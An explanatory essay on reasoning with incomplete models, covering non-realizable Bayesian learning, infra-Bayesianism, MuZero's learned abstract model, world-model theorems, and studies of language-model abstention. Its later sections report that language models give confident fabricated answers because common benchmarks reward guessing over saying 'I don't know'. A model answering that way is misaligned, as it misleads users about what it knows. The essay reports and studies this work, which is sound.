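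This makes diagnoses harder to keep track of, because adding a fault to a possible diagnosis can now make it impossible, so a list of minimal diagnoses no longer represents all the others. A more serious problem arises when the list of faults is incomplete. Suppose the second inverter is stuck at 1, which is not on the list. A tester puts in 0 and then 1, and reads 1 both times. The only explanation the list allows is that the first inverter is stuck at 0 and the second is fine, so the program would reason correctly from its list and still identify the wrong inverter. If the tester then put in 0 again and measured the wire between the inverters, it would read 1, which would rule out that explanation too and leave the program with none.

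Adding an "unknown" mode for each part prevents this, because the part's actual mode is then always on the list. However, an unknown fault is consistent with any output, so the program once again can't predict what a part will do from learning that it is broken. As de Kleer and colleagues point out, this defeats the purpose of listing the faults unless the program also uses probabilities.

Suppose that sticking at 0 is 100 times as common as all unknown faults together, and that the program treats the output of an unknown fault as a coin toss. If a broken inverter puts out 0 ten times in a row, the odds in favour of "stuck at 0" rise from 100 to 1 to about 100,000 to 1. If it then puts out a single 1, the odds fall to zero and the program falls back on the unknown mode, as it does whenever no known fault fits.

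But the coin toss is a new assumption. In the purely logical version, the program could withdraw its assumption about a part without replacing it. A probability calculation needs a number for each possible output, so de Kleer and Williams assume that a faulty part's outputs are random. A part whose errors follow a pattern would violate that assumption.

### An agent smaller than its world

Having to assign a probability to everything is a much bigger problem for a reasoner that has to predict the whole world. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a set of hypotheses, assigns each a probability, and raises the probability of those that predict best. Each hypothesis must itself give a probability for everything the reasoner might observe. The usual guarantees that this method succeeds require one of the hypotheses to be true, a condition called realizability.

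In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain why this condition fails for any agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Such an agent is smaller than its world, so it cannot store even one fully detailed description of that world. Someone playing a video game, by contrast, is outside the game and might be able to hold all of it in their head.

Bayesian reasoning keeps one guarantee without realizability, that is, even when the true hypothesis is not among those considered. Measure a forecast's loss as log₂(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to what happened, so that a probability of one half gives a loss of one bit. If the reasoner gives a hypothesis h prior probability π(h), its total loss exceeds that of h by at most log₂(1/π(h)). For a prior probability of one thousandth, this bound is about 10 bits, however long the sequence.

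A reasoner that leaves the truth out of its hypotheses may never settle on one. Suppose a coin is fair, but the reasoner considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 40% of the time and that it lands heads 60% of the time. If both start out equally probable, ten more heads than tails makes the 60% hypothesis about 58 times as probable as the other, and ten more tails than heads does the reverse. A fair coin will reach both leads again and again, so the reasoner will forever alternate between being nearly certain of one false hypothesis and nearly certain of the other. Demski and Garrabrant add that, without realizability, a reasoner's probabilities may not match frequencies, and its estimates of averages and hidden quantities may be badly wrong.

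A reasoner can also miss a simple rule that never fails. Imagine a sequence of binary digits in which every second digit copies the one before it, while the others follow no rule that the reasoner knows. Suppose it gives equal belief to two hypotheses:

- the free digits are coin tosses, and the second digits are copies;
- the free digits are always 1, and the second digits are coin tosses.

If the free digits all happen to be 1, every pair is 11. Both hypotheses give each pair a probability of one half, so their relative weights never change. By Bayes' rule, the reasoner gives a probability of 2/3 that the second digit will match, and still does after a million matches. Its total loss stays within the guarantee because good predictions of the free digits make up for poor predictions of the copies.

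### Models that leave most of the sequence open

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) lets a hypothesis constrain the second digits without constraining the free digits. An incomplete model is a convex set of probability distributions over infinite sequences (any weighted average of two members is also a member). For the copying rule, the set contains every distribution under which the second digits are certain to be copies. In some of these the free digits are coin tosses, in others they are all 1, and in others an opponent chooses them. The set assigns no odds among these possibilities. This is the probabilistic counterpart of dropping every assumption about M1 while keeping those about the rest of the circuit.

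An incomplete model can also restrict probabilities without specifying them exactly. Kosoy's example is a noisy sensor that has three possible readings and gives one of them at random 30% of the time. Each reading therefore has a probability of at least 0.1, whatever the sensor is pointed at, and the model places no other constraint on the probabilities.

Kosoy proves that a forecaster can learn every such rule on a list, provided that the list is countable, meaning that someone could number its entries 1, 2, 3 and so on. For any such list, there is a forecaster F with the following property. If the world's true distribution belongs to a model M on the list, then with probability 1

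lim (n→∞) dₙ( Fₙ(x₁…xₙ), Mₙ(x₁…xₙ) ) = 0.

Here x₁…xₙ are the first n observations, Fₙ is the forecast of everything to come, and Mₙ is a set containing the distributions that M still allows after those observations. The distance dₙ measures how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn the forecast into the nearest member of that set. It is rescaled as n grows so that the near future keeps its importance. The forecasts come to satisfy every rule on the list that the world satisfies. With the copying rule, the forecast probability of a match five pairs ahead, for example, tends to 1. This holds however complicated the free digits are, even if they depend on the forecasts.

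### The betting argument

Kosoy's proof treats the forecaster as a bookmaker that sells every bet at the price its forecast implies. The reasoner stuck at 2/3 would charge 2/3 for a ticket that pays 1 if the next pair matches. A gambler who knew the copying rule would keep making 1/3 on every pair.

A forecaster can avoid such losses by raising its price to 1, so that the gambler cannot profit from buying the ticket. More generally, it can put all its probability on the outcomes that pay the gambler most, so that the price equals the highest possible payout. The gambler may change the bet in response to the forecast, so proving that a suitable forecast always exists requires a fixed-point theorem. To handle infinitely many gamblers, Kosoy gives them limited budgets and shrinking weights and pools their bets. The pool cannot make a profit and no gambler can lose more than its budget, so no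 gambler can win without limit.

Each incomplete model then gets its own gamblers. Convexity matters because a flat surface can separate a closed convex set from any forecast outside it. That surface corresponds to a bet whose expected payout is higher than its price under every distribution in the set. If the world fits the model but the forecasts keep straying from the set by some fixed distance, a gambler placing these bets will almost surely win without limit. No gambler can do that, so the forecasts must approach the set.

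The theorem shows that a suitable forecaster exists, but not how fast it learns, and Kosoy leaves aside how much computation it would need.

### A universal predictor that learns partial rules

Kosoy built this forecaster for the purpose, which leaves open whether more familiar predictors also learn partial rules. The best-known ideal predictor is Solomonoff induction, a form of Bayesian reasoning whose hypotheses are all possible computer programs, with more weight on shorter ones. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed that its ordinary version can fail on the copying rule itself. They used the predictor's own forecasts to choose the free digits, and produced a sequence in which it keeps returning to forecasts well short of certainty about the copies. (Its probabilities can add up to less than 1, because some programs never produce a next digit. A version that rescales them does learn the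 rule.)

In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) proved that a different version learns all computable rules of this kind, including rules that only set limits on a probability. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can settle. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that use the same oracle, and answers at random where any definite answer would create a paradox. This lets the predictor use hypotheses that refer to its own forecasts.

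Kusum uses a hypothesis that follows the copying rule on the second digits and repeats the predictor's own forecasts on the free ones. The Bayesian guarantee limits how far the predictor can fall behind this hypothesis in total. The two make the same forecasts on the free digits, so the predictor can't make up for poor predictions of the copies there. Its errors on the copies must therefore approach zero.

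The proof also limits the total error. Suppose a rule sets a lower and an upper limit on the probability that the next digit is 1, and let dₜ be the distance by which the forecast at step t falls outside those limits. Then

2 E[ Σ dₜ² ] ≤ (K + C) ln 2,

where E is the expected value, K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the limits, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on the rule. If K + C were 100 bits, the forecasts would be off by more than 0.1 at most about 3,500 times on average, in an infinite sequence. Kosoy's theorem covers many more kinds of model, but has no such bound. On the other hand, agents with reflective oracles need unlimited processing power, as Demski and Garrabrant note, so Kusum's predictor is hardly an agent smaller than its world.

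### Planning for the worst case

An agent also has to act. If its model allows many distributions, each course of action has many expected rewards, and the agent needs some way to compare them. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Kosoy and Alexander Appel set out in 2020, scores each policy by the lowest expected reward that the model allows, and chooses the policy with the highest score:

π* = argmax over π of ( min over μ in M of E[reward | π, μ] ).

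The agent still averages over uncertainties for which it has odds, such as the roll of a fair die. It plans for the worst only where it has no odds, which is called Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight. If the set contains just one distribution, the rule is the ordinary Bayesian one. After each observation, the agent records how well its policy would have done in the cases that did not occur. This record stops the worst case from shifting in a way that would make the agent abandon a plan it was right to adopt.

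Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small working version in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. In one test, the agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with one between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown process resets both probabilities before every turn. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second machine, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. A Bayesian agent must assign odds to the possible settings, and some odds lead it to play the first machine, where it may get only 0.3. But Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with uniform odds would also play the second machine, so the test mainly shows how much a Bayesian agent's play depends on odds that the facts do not settle.

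Another test was Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave an open box containing $1. Taking only the closed box earns more on average if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the infra-Bayesian agent switched to that choice at that point. The agent had a full description of the set-up, so this tested its decision rule and not its ability to learn.

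In the most informative test, an agent must find out which of two slot machines pays out 70% of the time and which pays out 30%. The trap is that in a risky world, the better machine also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to its world being risky. An agent's regret is how much less it expects to earn than an agent that knew everything from the start.

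| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The last two rows show that the worst-case rule is too cautious in mostly safe worlds, where the infra-Bayesian agent's regret was about 100 times the Bayesian's. The better machine's average reward is 0.4 higher per turn, so a regret of 39.6 in a safe world means the agent played the worse machine 99 times. It had little chance to correct itself, because it could learn that a machine was safe only by playing it.

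A defender of the worst-case rule can reply that the loss from needless caution was about 39, compared with about 600 from misplaced confidence. That comparison favours caution only if risky worlds are common enough, and an agent that knew how common they were could use those odds instead of the worst-case rule, which is meant for agents without them. A designer can also make the agent less cautious by narrowing the set of worlds it considers, or by supplying odds where past cases provide them. The choice of set matters a great deal, because a single disastrous world can determine the whole policy, however far-fetched it is.

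## MuZero plans with a model that leaves out most of the world

In Kosoy's theory, someone has to supply the list of incomplete models, but a program can also learn what to leave out. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind described MuZero, a program they built that does this. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, planned its moves with a perfect simulator of the game, supplied by its programmers. MuZero had no simulator, so it learned a model from play.

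Earlier programs that learned models of video games often tried to predict the whole screen, pixel by pixel. This takes a lot of computation, and most pixels have no effect on the score. MuZero predicts only what it needs to choose a move.

### How MuZero chooses a move

MuZero's model consists of three functions, all of them neural networks:

- The representation function h turns recent boards or screens into a hidden state, which is an array of numbers: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ).
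- The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state: rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
- The prediction function f takes a hidden state and returns a policy, which gives each action a probability, and a value, which estimates the total reward still to come: pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ).

In chess, MuZero applies h to the real board once per move. It then explores possible continuations by applying g repeatedly, without going back to a board.

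These continuations form a tree, which MuZero searches in many short runs called simulations. At each point in the tree, a simulation follows the action with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)).

Q(a) is the average value found so far after action a, P(a) is the probability the policy gives that action, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries at that point in the tree, and c is nearly constant. The second term is larger for actions with a higher probability under the policy, and it shrinks as the search tries them more often. When a simulation reaches an untried action, g computes the new hidden state, f evaluates it, and the program updates the averages along the path with the result. After 800 simulations in a board game, or 50 in an Atari video game, MuZero picks an action, favouring those it tried most. It checks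 the legality of moves only at the root of the tree, and nothing enforces the rules further down.

To train the model, the program takes a segment of a past game, encodes the segment's first position with h, and applies g once for each of the next five actions played. It compares the predictions at each step with three targets.

| Prediction | Target |
|---|---|
| Policy | how often the search tried each action at that point in the game |
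| Value | the final result in board games; in Atari, the rewards of the next several steps plus the search's estimate of the rest |
| Reward | the reward the game gave |

The search usually finds better moves than the policy alone, so training the policy to copy the search's moves improves it. The improved policy then makes later searches better.

Apart from a standard penalty on large network weights, MuZero is trained only to predict rewards, values and good moves. Its hidden states do not have to match the true state of the game or contain enough information to redraw the board or screen. The model could drop any detail that never helped with these predictions without doing worse in training.

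MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. Its median score on 57 Atari games was 2,041% of a human tester's level, compared with 1,921% for the best earlier program.

### What a model can safely leave out

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when a model like this is good enough. Their definition uses the Bellman operator, which scores a state by looking one step ahead. For a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state, it is

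T_π[v](s) = E[ r(s, A) + γ v(S′) ].

Here A is the action that π chooses in state s, r is the reward, S′ is the next state, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Applying the operator repeatedly to any starting v converges to the true value of following π.

A model has its own rewards and transition probabilities, and so its own operator T̃_π. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, if

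T̃_π v = T_π v for every π in Π and every v in V.

In a simple example, a robot on a three-by-three grid earns 1 point for entering the top right corner, which ends the run. Every tile is red or blue and changes colour at random, but colour never affects the robot's movement or reward. There are 9 positions and 512 colour patterns, which makes 4,608 states. With γ = 0.9, heading straight for the corner is worth 1 from a neighbouring tile and 0.729 from the opposite corner, whatever the colours. If the functions in V depend only on position, a model in which every tile stays red always gives the right answer. The robot can therefore drop colour and keep nine states, much as Ashby's first observer merged states and could still predict the machine.

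If V also includes a function that equals 1 when the robot's tile is red and 0 when it is blue, a model has to get the colours right, because the function's expected value one step ahead depends on the chance that the next tile is red. Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of value-equivalent models shrinks as the sets of policies and functions grow. If those sets include every policy and every function, only the true model is left.

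Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) loosened the requirement in *Proper Value Equivalence*, so that a model only has to give each policy in the set its correct value. They prove that a model that does this for every deterministic policy leads to an optimal plan, even if it gets much else about the world wrong. Without further information, leaving out even one of these policies is risky, because it might be the only optimal one.

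In the grid world, the robot's model leaves out colour, so it can't evaluate the policy "move towards the corner only when standing on red". We know this does no harm, because going straight to the corner is always at least as good. But if the owner started fining the robot for standing on red tiles, the model would be useless for finding the cheapest route, however well it had worked before.

### What researchers found inside MuZero

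Grimm and colleagues also showed that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training pushes its model towards proper value equivalence. But the training data come from MuZero's own games, so they contain little information about strategies it never plays.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tests how much this matters. The researchers trained MuZero on Breakout and two simple control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and compared the rewards its model predicted for sequences of actions with the rewards those actions actually earned. Predictions one step ahead were almost perfect. The errors grew over five or ten steps, even for MuZero's usual behaviour, and were larger for sequences that MuZero was unlikely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also gave inaccurate values for the better strategies that the same program learned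 later. More searching with such a model will not show that these strategies are better, so the program has to play more.

He and colleagues then removed the policy's guidance, so that the search treated all actions alike. To isolate the model's contribution, they also replaced the value estimates with random continuations. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, the unguided search failed completely. They concluded that the policy both saves time and keeps the search to actions for which the model is fairly accurate.

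In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) examined the hidden states themselves, using a task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. They computed the hidden states for one successful run in two ways, first by encoding every real observation with h, and then by encoding only the starting observation and letting g compute the rest. The two sets of hidden states described the same run but ended up in completely different regions of the space of possible states. Training does not require them to match. f might still make correct predictions from both kinds of state, but what the network learns from one kind may not carry over to the other.

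In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero together with an extra network that turns hidden states back into pictures. In Go and in Gomoku, where five stones in a row win, the pictures were accurate for a few steps but blurred by step 20. They were worse in Atari games, and in Breakout even the picture of the current screen lacked the ball. Training with the extra network favored hidden states that preserved the picture, so ordinary MuZero may preserve less. The Gomoku search trees contained impossible positions, such as a stone placed on an occupied point, and positions in which play continued after someone had won.

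MuZero still plays well, partly because the search averages many estimates. Guei and colleagues found that in Go and Gomoku some estimates were too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancelled. Longer searches kept improving play in those two games, but searches with thousands of simulations made play worse in Breakout and Ms. Pacman. Schrittwieser and colleagues had found that MuZero's model of Go worked as well as a perfect simulator in searches 100 times as long as those used in training.

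MuZero's abstract model is therefore dependable for choosing among moves that MuZero might plausibly make, which is what it was trained to do. A coach who used the same model to assess a beginner's very different strategy would be applying it to situations that its training had hardly covered. This is a distribution shift, even though the rules of the game are the same.

### Why a general agent cannot leave out as much

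MuZero learns each game separately and has one aim in each. An agent that can pursue many different goals has to model more of the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this claim in *General agents contain world models*. People use "world model" for many things, including video generators, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out. But Richens and colleagues use it to mean an approximation, with limited error, of the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.

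Their theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent always sees the current state, receives a goal, and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the door, then open it", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.

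The agent does not have to be perfect. It has to satisfy a regret bound, which says that for every goal of depth n or less,

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds).

If δ is 0.25 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this one must succeed at least 60% of the time.

Someone can then extract the probabilities by watching what the agent chooses. Suppose a robot faces a door that opens on 70% of pushes and then swings shut. Give the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

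- ring a bell now, and then have the door open at most k times in the next ten pushes;
- flash a light now, and then have the door open more than k times in the next ten pushes.

The robot's first action shows which outcome it is aiming for. With k = 6, the door has a 65% chance of opening more than six times, so the best robot flashes the light. With k = 7, the door has a 62% chance of opening at most seven times, so the robot rings the bell. The switch at 7 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.7. A robot with δ = 0.2 would have to make the same choices, while one with δ = 0.5 might switch at 6 or 8 instead.

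More pushes make the goal deeper and the estimate finer. The theorem says that the error in the estimate of P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.0075 at depth 10,001. Even an agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate would reveal P to within about 0.022 at depth 10,001.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error still fell in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

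The theorem establishes more than the good regulator theorem, which can count a constant response as a model. The probabilities recovered from the agent's choices predict what will happen next, but the theorem does not show that the agent uses them to plan.

In the grid world, an agent that can pursue any such goal might have to reach a red tile and then a blue one, so it can't drop colour from its model. Adding goals, like adding functions to V, rules out more of the simplified models. Some omissions remain possible. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent which pursues only immediate outcomes doesn't need to learn the transition probabilities. A general agent can also be badly wrong about rare events. For a transition with probability 0.001, the permitted error at depth 1,001 with δ = 0.1 is about 0.0015, so the agent could treat the event as impossible. The theorem also takes the list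 of states as given, so if the list includes doors but not atoms, the agent doesn't need a model of atoms.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. An agent may now choose at random, as long as δ is below 0.5. At δ = 0.5, an agent could toss a coin between the bell and the light every time, and its choices would reveal nothing. The error still falls in proportion to 1/√n, though the limit is looser.

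Cifuentes also proved that much simpler goals are enough for an agent that does not randomize. An optimal robot would rather try for three openings in a row (34%) than one failure (30%), but would choose one failure over four openings in a row (24%). From these two choices alone, we can infer that the door's probability of opening is between 0.68 and 0.72.

The theorem also holds when the agent sees only part of the state, and even when every state looks the same to it. The goals still refer to the real states, and with no time limit the agent can achieve them by wandering at random. It only has to get the first choice right, which requires knowing which outcome is more likely. It may succeed without finding out. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that saw nothing useful could be optimal without knowing anything about the world. He adds that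 the result might also fail if slow success counted for less. So how much an agent with limited senses can leave out depends on whether its goals concern the world or only its observations of it.

### "Artificial Addition" and building what nobody understands

MuZero's designers did not tell it what to keep in its hidden states, and did not need to know. *Artificial Addition*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), had ridiculed the hope of building intelligence this way. It imagines people who can add by instinct without knowing how. Their calculators store sums that experts have typed in for numbers from 0 to 100, which takes 10,201 entries, and give an error for 200 + 200. Some people propose that calculators should learn more sums by watching apples or reading the Web. Others want to evolve an adding machine, wait for faster computers, or train neural networks to add without anyone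 understanding how they do it. Nobody tries to find out what addition is, although the 100 sums of single digits and a rule for carrying would be enough for numbers of any length. Yudkowsky concludes that when the basic problem is ignorance, clever ways of getting round it backfire.

The neural network proposal has since worked, and it is roughly how people build today's leading AI systems. MuZero plays chess better than any human, although nobody programmed in how a knight moves. The essay was wrong insofar as it claimed that people cannot build a capable machine before they understand the capability.

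MuZero did depend on insights about learning and planning, such as using the results of a search to train the policy that guides the next search. These insights explain very little about what makes a chess position good, so people can evidently understand how a machine learns without understanding what it has learned.

The essay's other warning, about relying on answers you could not work out yourself, has lasted better. Someone who knows the rule for carrying can say in advance that it will work for 200 + 200. MuZero can evaluate positions that nobody has ever played, which a stored table cannot do, but its designers could not say in advance where its model would stop being accurate, so He and colleagues had to test it to find out. Richens and colleagues' method can recover the probabilities implicit in an agent's choices, but these also form a table and do not explain how the agent arrives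 at its answers.

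## How language models recognise what they do not know

Suppose someone makes up a name, Michael Batkin, and asks a language model which sport he plays. A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word of a text, and "tennis" would be a plausible next word. A better answer is that the model has no information about this person. Researchers call a confident false answer a hallucination, and they call declining to answer for lack of information abstention. Unlike MuZero, a language model that abstained at the right times would warn its users when they could not rely on it.

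### A default of not answering

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models, handles such questions. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of activity inside the network that correspond to concepts, such as "Texas". They found three steps:

- When someone asks a question, "can't answer" features are active by default, and they lead the model to reply that it lacks the information.
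- If the question is about someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features become active and suppress the "can't answer" features, so the model answers.
- If the question is about Michael Batkin, the "known entity" features stay inactive, and the model declines to answer.

When the researchers then artificially switched on the network's features for a known answer, the model answered quite consistently that Michael Batkin plays chess.

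The same misfire can happen without interference, when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. The familiar name suppresses the default, and the model produces a plausible answer. On this account, the mechanism responds to whether a name is familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether the model can supply the fact requested. People who use a zip every day make a similar mistake when they assume they could explain how it works.

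### Steering a feature and using it

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) reports similar features in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model whose internals anyone can inspect. One is more active when the model can recall facts about a film, city, song or athlete, and another when it cannot. Artificially strengthening a feature, called steering, could make the model refuse questions about things it knew or invent details about things it did not.

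Steering shows that a feature can control abstention. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (October 2026) examined whether Gemma ordinarily relies on such a feature. They first repeated the published experiment on 400 questions about unfamiliar things. Strengthening the "unknown entity" feature raised abstentions from 132 to 316.

However, the steering had pushed the feature to about 118, when its typical value was 5 and its highest natural value was about 32. Che and Li therefore took 400 new questions and set the feature to chosen values at the last word or word fragment of each name.

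| "Unknown entity" feature | Abstentions out of 400 |
|---|---|
| left alone | 148 |
| set to 15.5, near the top of its usual range | 154 |
| set to about 117, far outside that range | 196 |

The rise from 148 to 154 is small enough to be due to chance. The extreme setting had a clear effect, though a smaller one than the original steering, which also changed the rest of the prompt.

Che and Li also matched 148 questions about unfamiliar things with similar questions about familiar ones. Gemma abstained 28 percentage points more often on the unfamiliar ones. Copying the "unknown entity" feature's value from each unfamiliar question into its familiar partner reproduced only 12% of that gap, and copying in the other direction removed only 7%. Doing the same with the "known entity" feature reproduced 5% of the gap and removed 20%. All four results are compatible with no effect.

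In another test, Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 points higher when a question used a common name, such as the video game title "Battlefield Play4Free", than when it used a rare one, such as "BFP4F". Copying the full internal state at one point in the network from the common-name question to the rare-name question recovered almost all of the difference. Copying only the "known entity" feature recovered none, so the useful information was present at that point, but this feature did not carry it.

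The method can detect a real effect. When Che and Li applied it to a pattern of activity associated with instructions to refuse, a setting within the natural range raised refusals by 29 points.

The study concludes that steering alone does not show that a model uses a feature, since a strong enough intervention can produce behaviour that normally arises in another way. It also concludes that these two features account for little of Gemma's ordinary abstention, but it does not identify the mechanism that does. A broader pattern that separates familiar from unfamiliar things did better in some tests. Removing it eliminated 61% of the gap in Gemma but only 7% in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Installing it reproduced 27% of the gap in Gemma and 89% in Llama. Removal may understate a pattern's role, because other parts of the network can compensate.

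Che and Li did not test Claude, so their results do not refute Anthropic's account. Anthropic made Claude say that Michael Batkin plays chess, which, like the 316 abstentions, is evidence of control. Anthropic also traced connections between the features, though its method captured only a fraction of Claude's computation. A stronger test would set the features to values they have when Claude is asked ordinary questions.

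### Questions that have no answer

A vet prescribes 5 mg of a drug per kilogram of body weight, and the owner asks a chatbot how much to give the dog without mentioning its weight. The model may know all about the drug and still should not name a dose. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on questions like this, using 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. They sorted the questions into six groups:

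- nobody knows the answer;
- the question rests on a false assumption;
- the answer may have changed since the model's training;
- the answer depends on personal opinion;
- the background information is incomplete, as with the dog;
- it is unclear what the person is asking.

Models abstained well on some datasets but almost never abstained on others. Model size made little difference, as the Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) abstained about equally well.

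Kirichenko and colleagues expected that training a model to reason step by step might help it notice missing information. They compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from, and found that reasoning training made abstention worse by 24% on average. It worsened even on mathematics problems that the researchers had made unsolvable by deleting everything before the final question. The reasoning models often invented the missing numbers. Their written reasoning contained more expressions of doubt, but they still gave a definite answer.

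This study compared only two pairs of models, which are now old, but a separate comparison points the same way. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu models saved at successive stages of training and found that abstention worsened after the stage that rewarded answers a program could check. Instructions describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model, so part of the failure came from the models' default behaviour.

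### Testing models on things that do not exist

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) study cases like Michael Batkin's, using more than 60,000 invented terms, events and other names built from pieces of existing ones. For example, they combined "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule", then replaced "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" to make "entermolecule chemistry". They discarded any name that appeared in a collection of text with over 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Some of the remaining names may still refer to something, but for nearly all of them, any answer that states facts about them is made up.

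Six widely used models gave non-abstaining answers 16% of the time when asked whether something existed, and 33% when asked what it meant. For invented terms, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 3% on the first question to 35% on the second. A model can therefore answer correctly that something does not exist, yet still define it when a question assumes that it does.

Jung and Gonen also found high rates of invention in reasoning models, but they mostly compared unrelated models, so other differences in training could explain this. When they adjusted the reasoning effort of one model, it produced fewer inventions at medium effort than at low effort, among the answers it finished. AbstentionBench had found that longer reasoning generally did not help models abstain and sometimes made them worse at it. The two results suggest that what training rewards may matter more than how long a model reasons.

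A low rate of fabrication can also be misleading. Several of the models that abstained most on nonexistent things also abstained more often on common ones. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions closely and found that 11 contained false or invented information about something related. Web search often helps because a search for an invented term finds nothing, but a search for a rare disease may return a few pages even though the model's training covered the disease poorly.

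### Why guessing earns a higher score

Suppose a test asks for a stranger's birthday and gives 1 point for the right date and nothing for anything else. A random guess has an expected score of

(1/365) × 1 + (364/365) × 0 ≈ 0.0027.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) argues that ordinary tests encourage developers to build models that guess. It gives the example of a model asked for a birthday it does not know. Answering "I don't know" scores 0. A guess is almost certainly wrong, but it is the better strategy because it has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, which adds up to about 27 points over 10,000 such questions. The paper also gives results for two of the company's models on a set of factual questions.

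| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

o4-mini is more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini if accuracy means the share of all questions answered correctly. But when o4-mini gave an answer, it was right only about 24% of the time, compared with 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

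They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and then subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 95% sure expects to gain 0.5 points by answering, and one that is 80% sure expects to lose 1.

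Kalai and colleagues trace the errors in these guesses to the first stage of training, rather than to scoring. In that stage, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Spelling follows patterns that the model can learn, but birthdays follow no such pattern. The share of birthdays that appear only once in the text can be used to estimate the share that never appear. If 20% appear only once, the researchers expect a model with only this training to invent at least 20% of birthdays. Later training could teach it to abstain instead, unless that training also rewards guesses.

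### How often leading models guessed in autumn 2026

The testing firm Artificial Analysis penalises wrong answers in its benchmark *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which covers fields such as law, health and software. The benchmark reports a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. A model can therefore lower this rate by abstaining.

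| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | high | 4% |

The firm published the figure for Claude Opus 5.5 in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* in October, and the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* in November. Earlier in 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model on the previous version of the test, at 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*. The firm has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the old and new figures are not strictly comparable.

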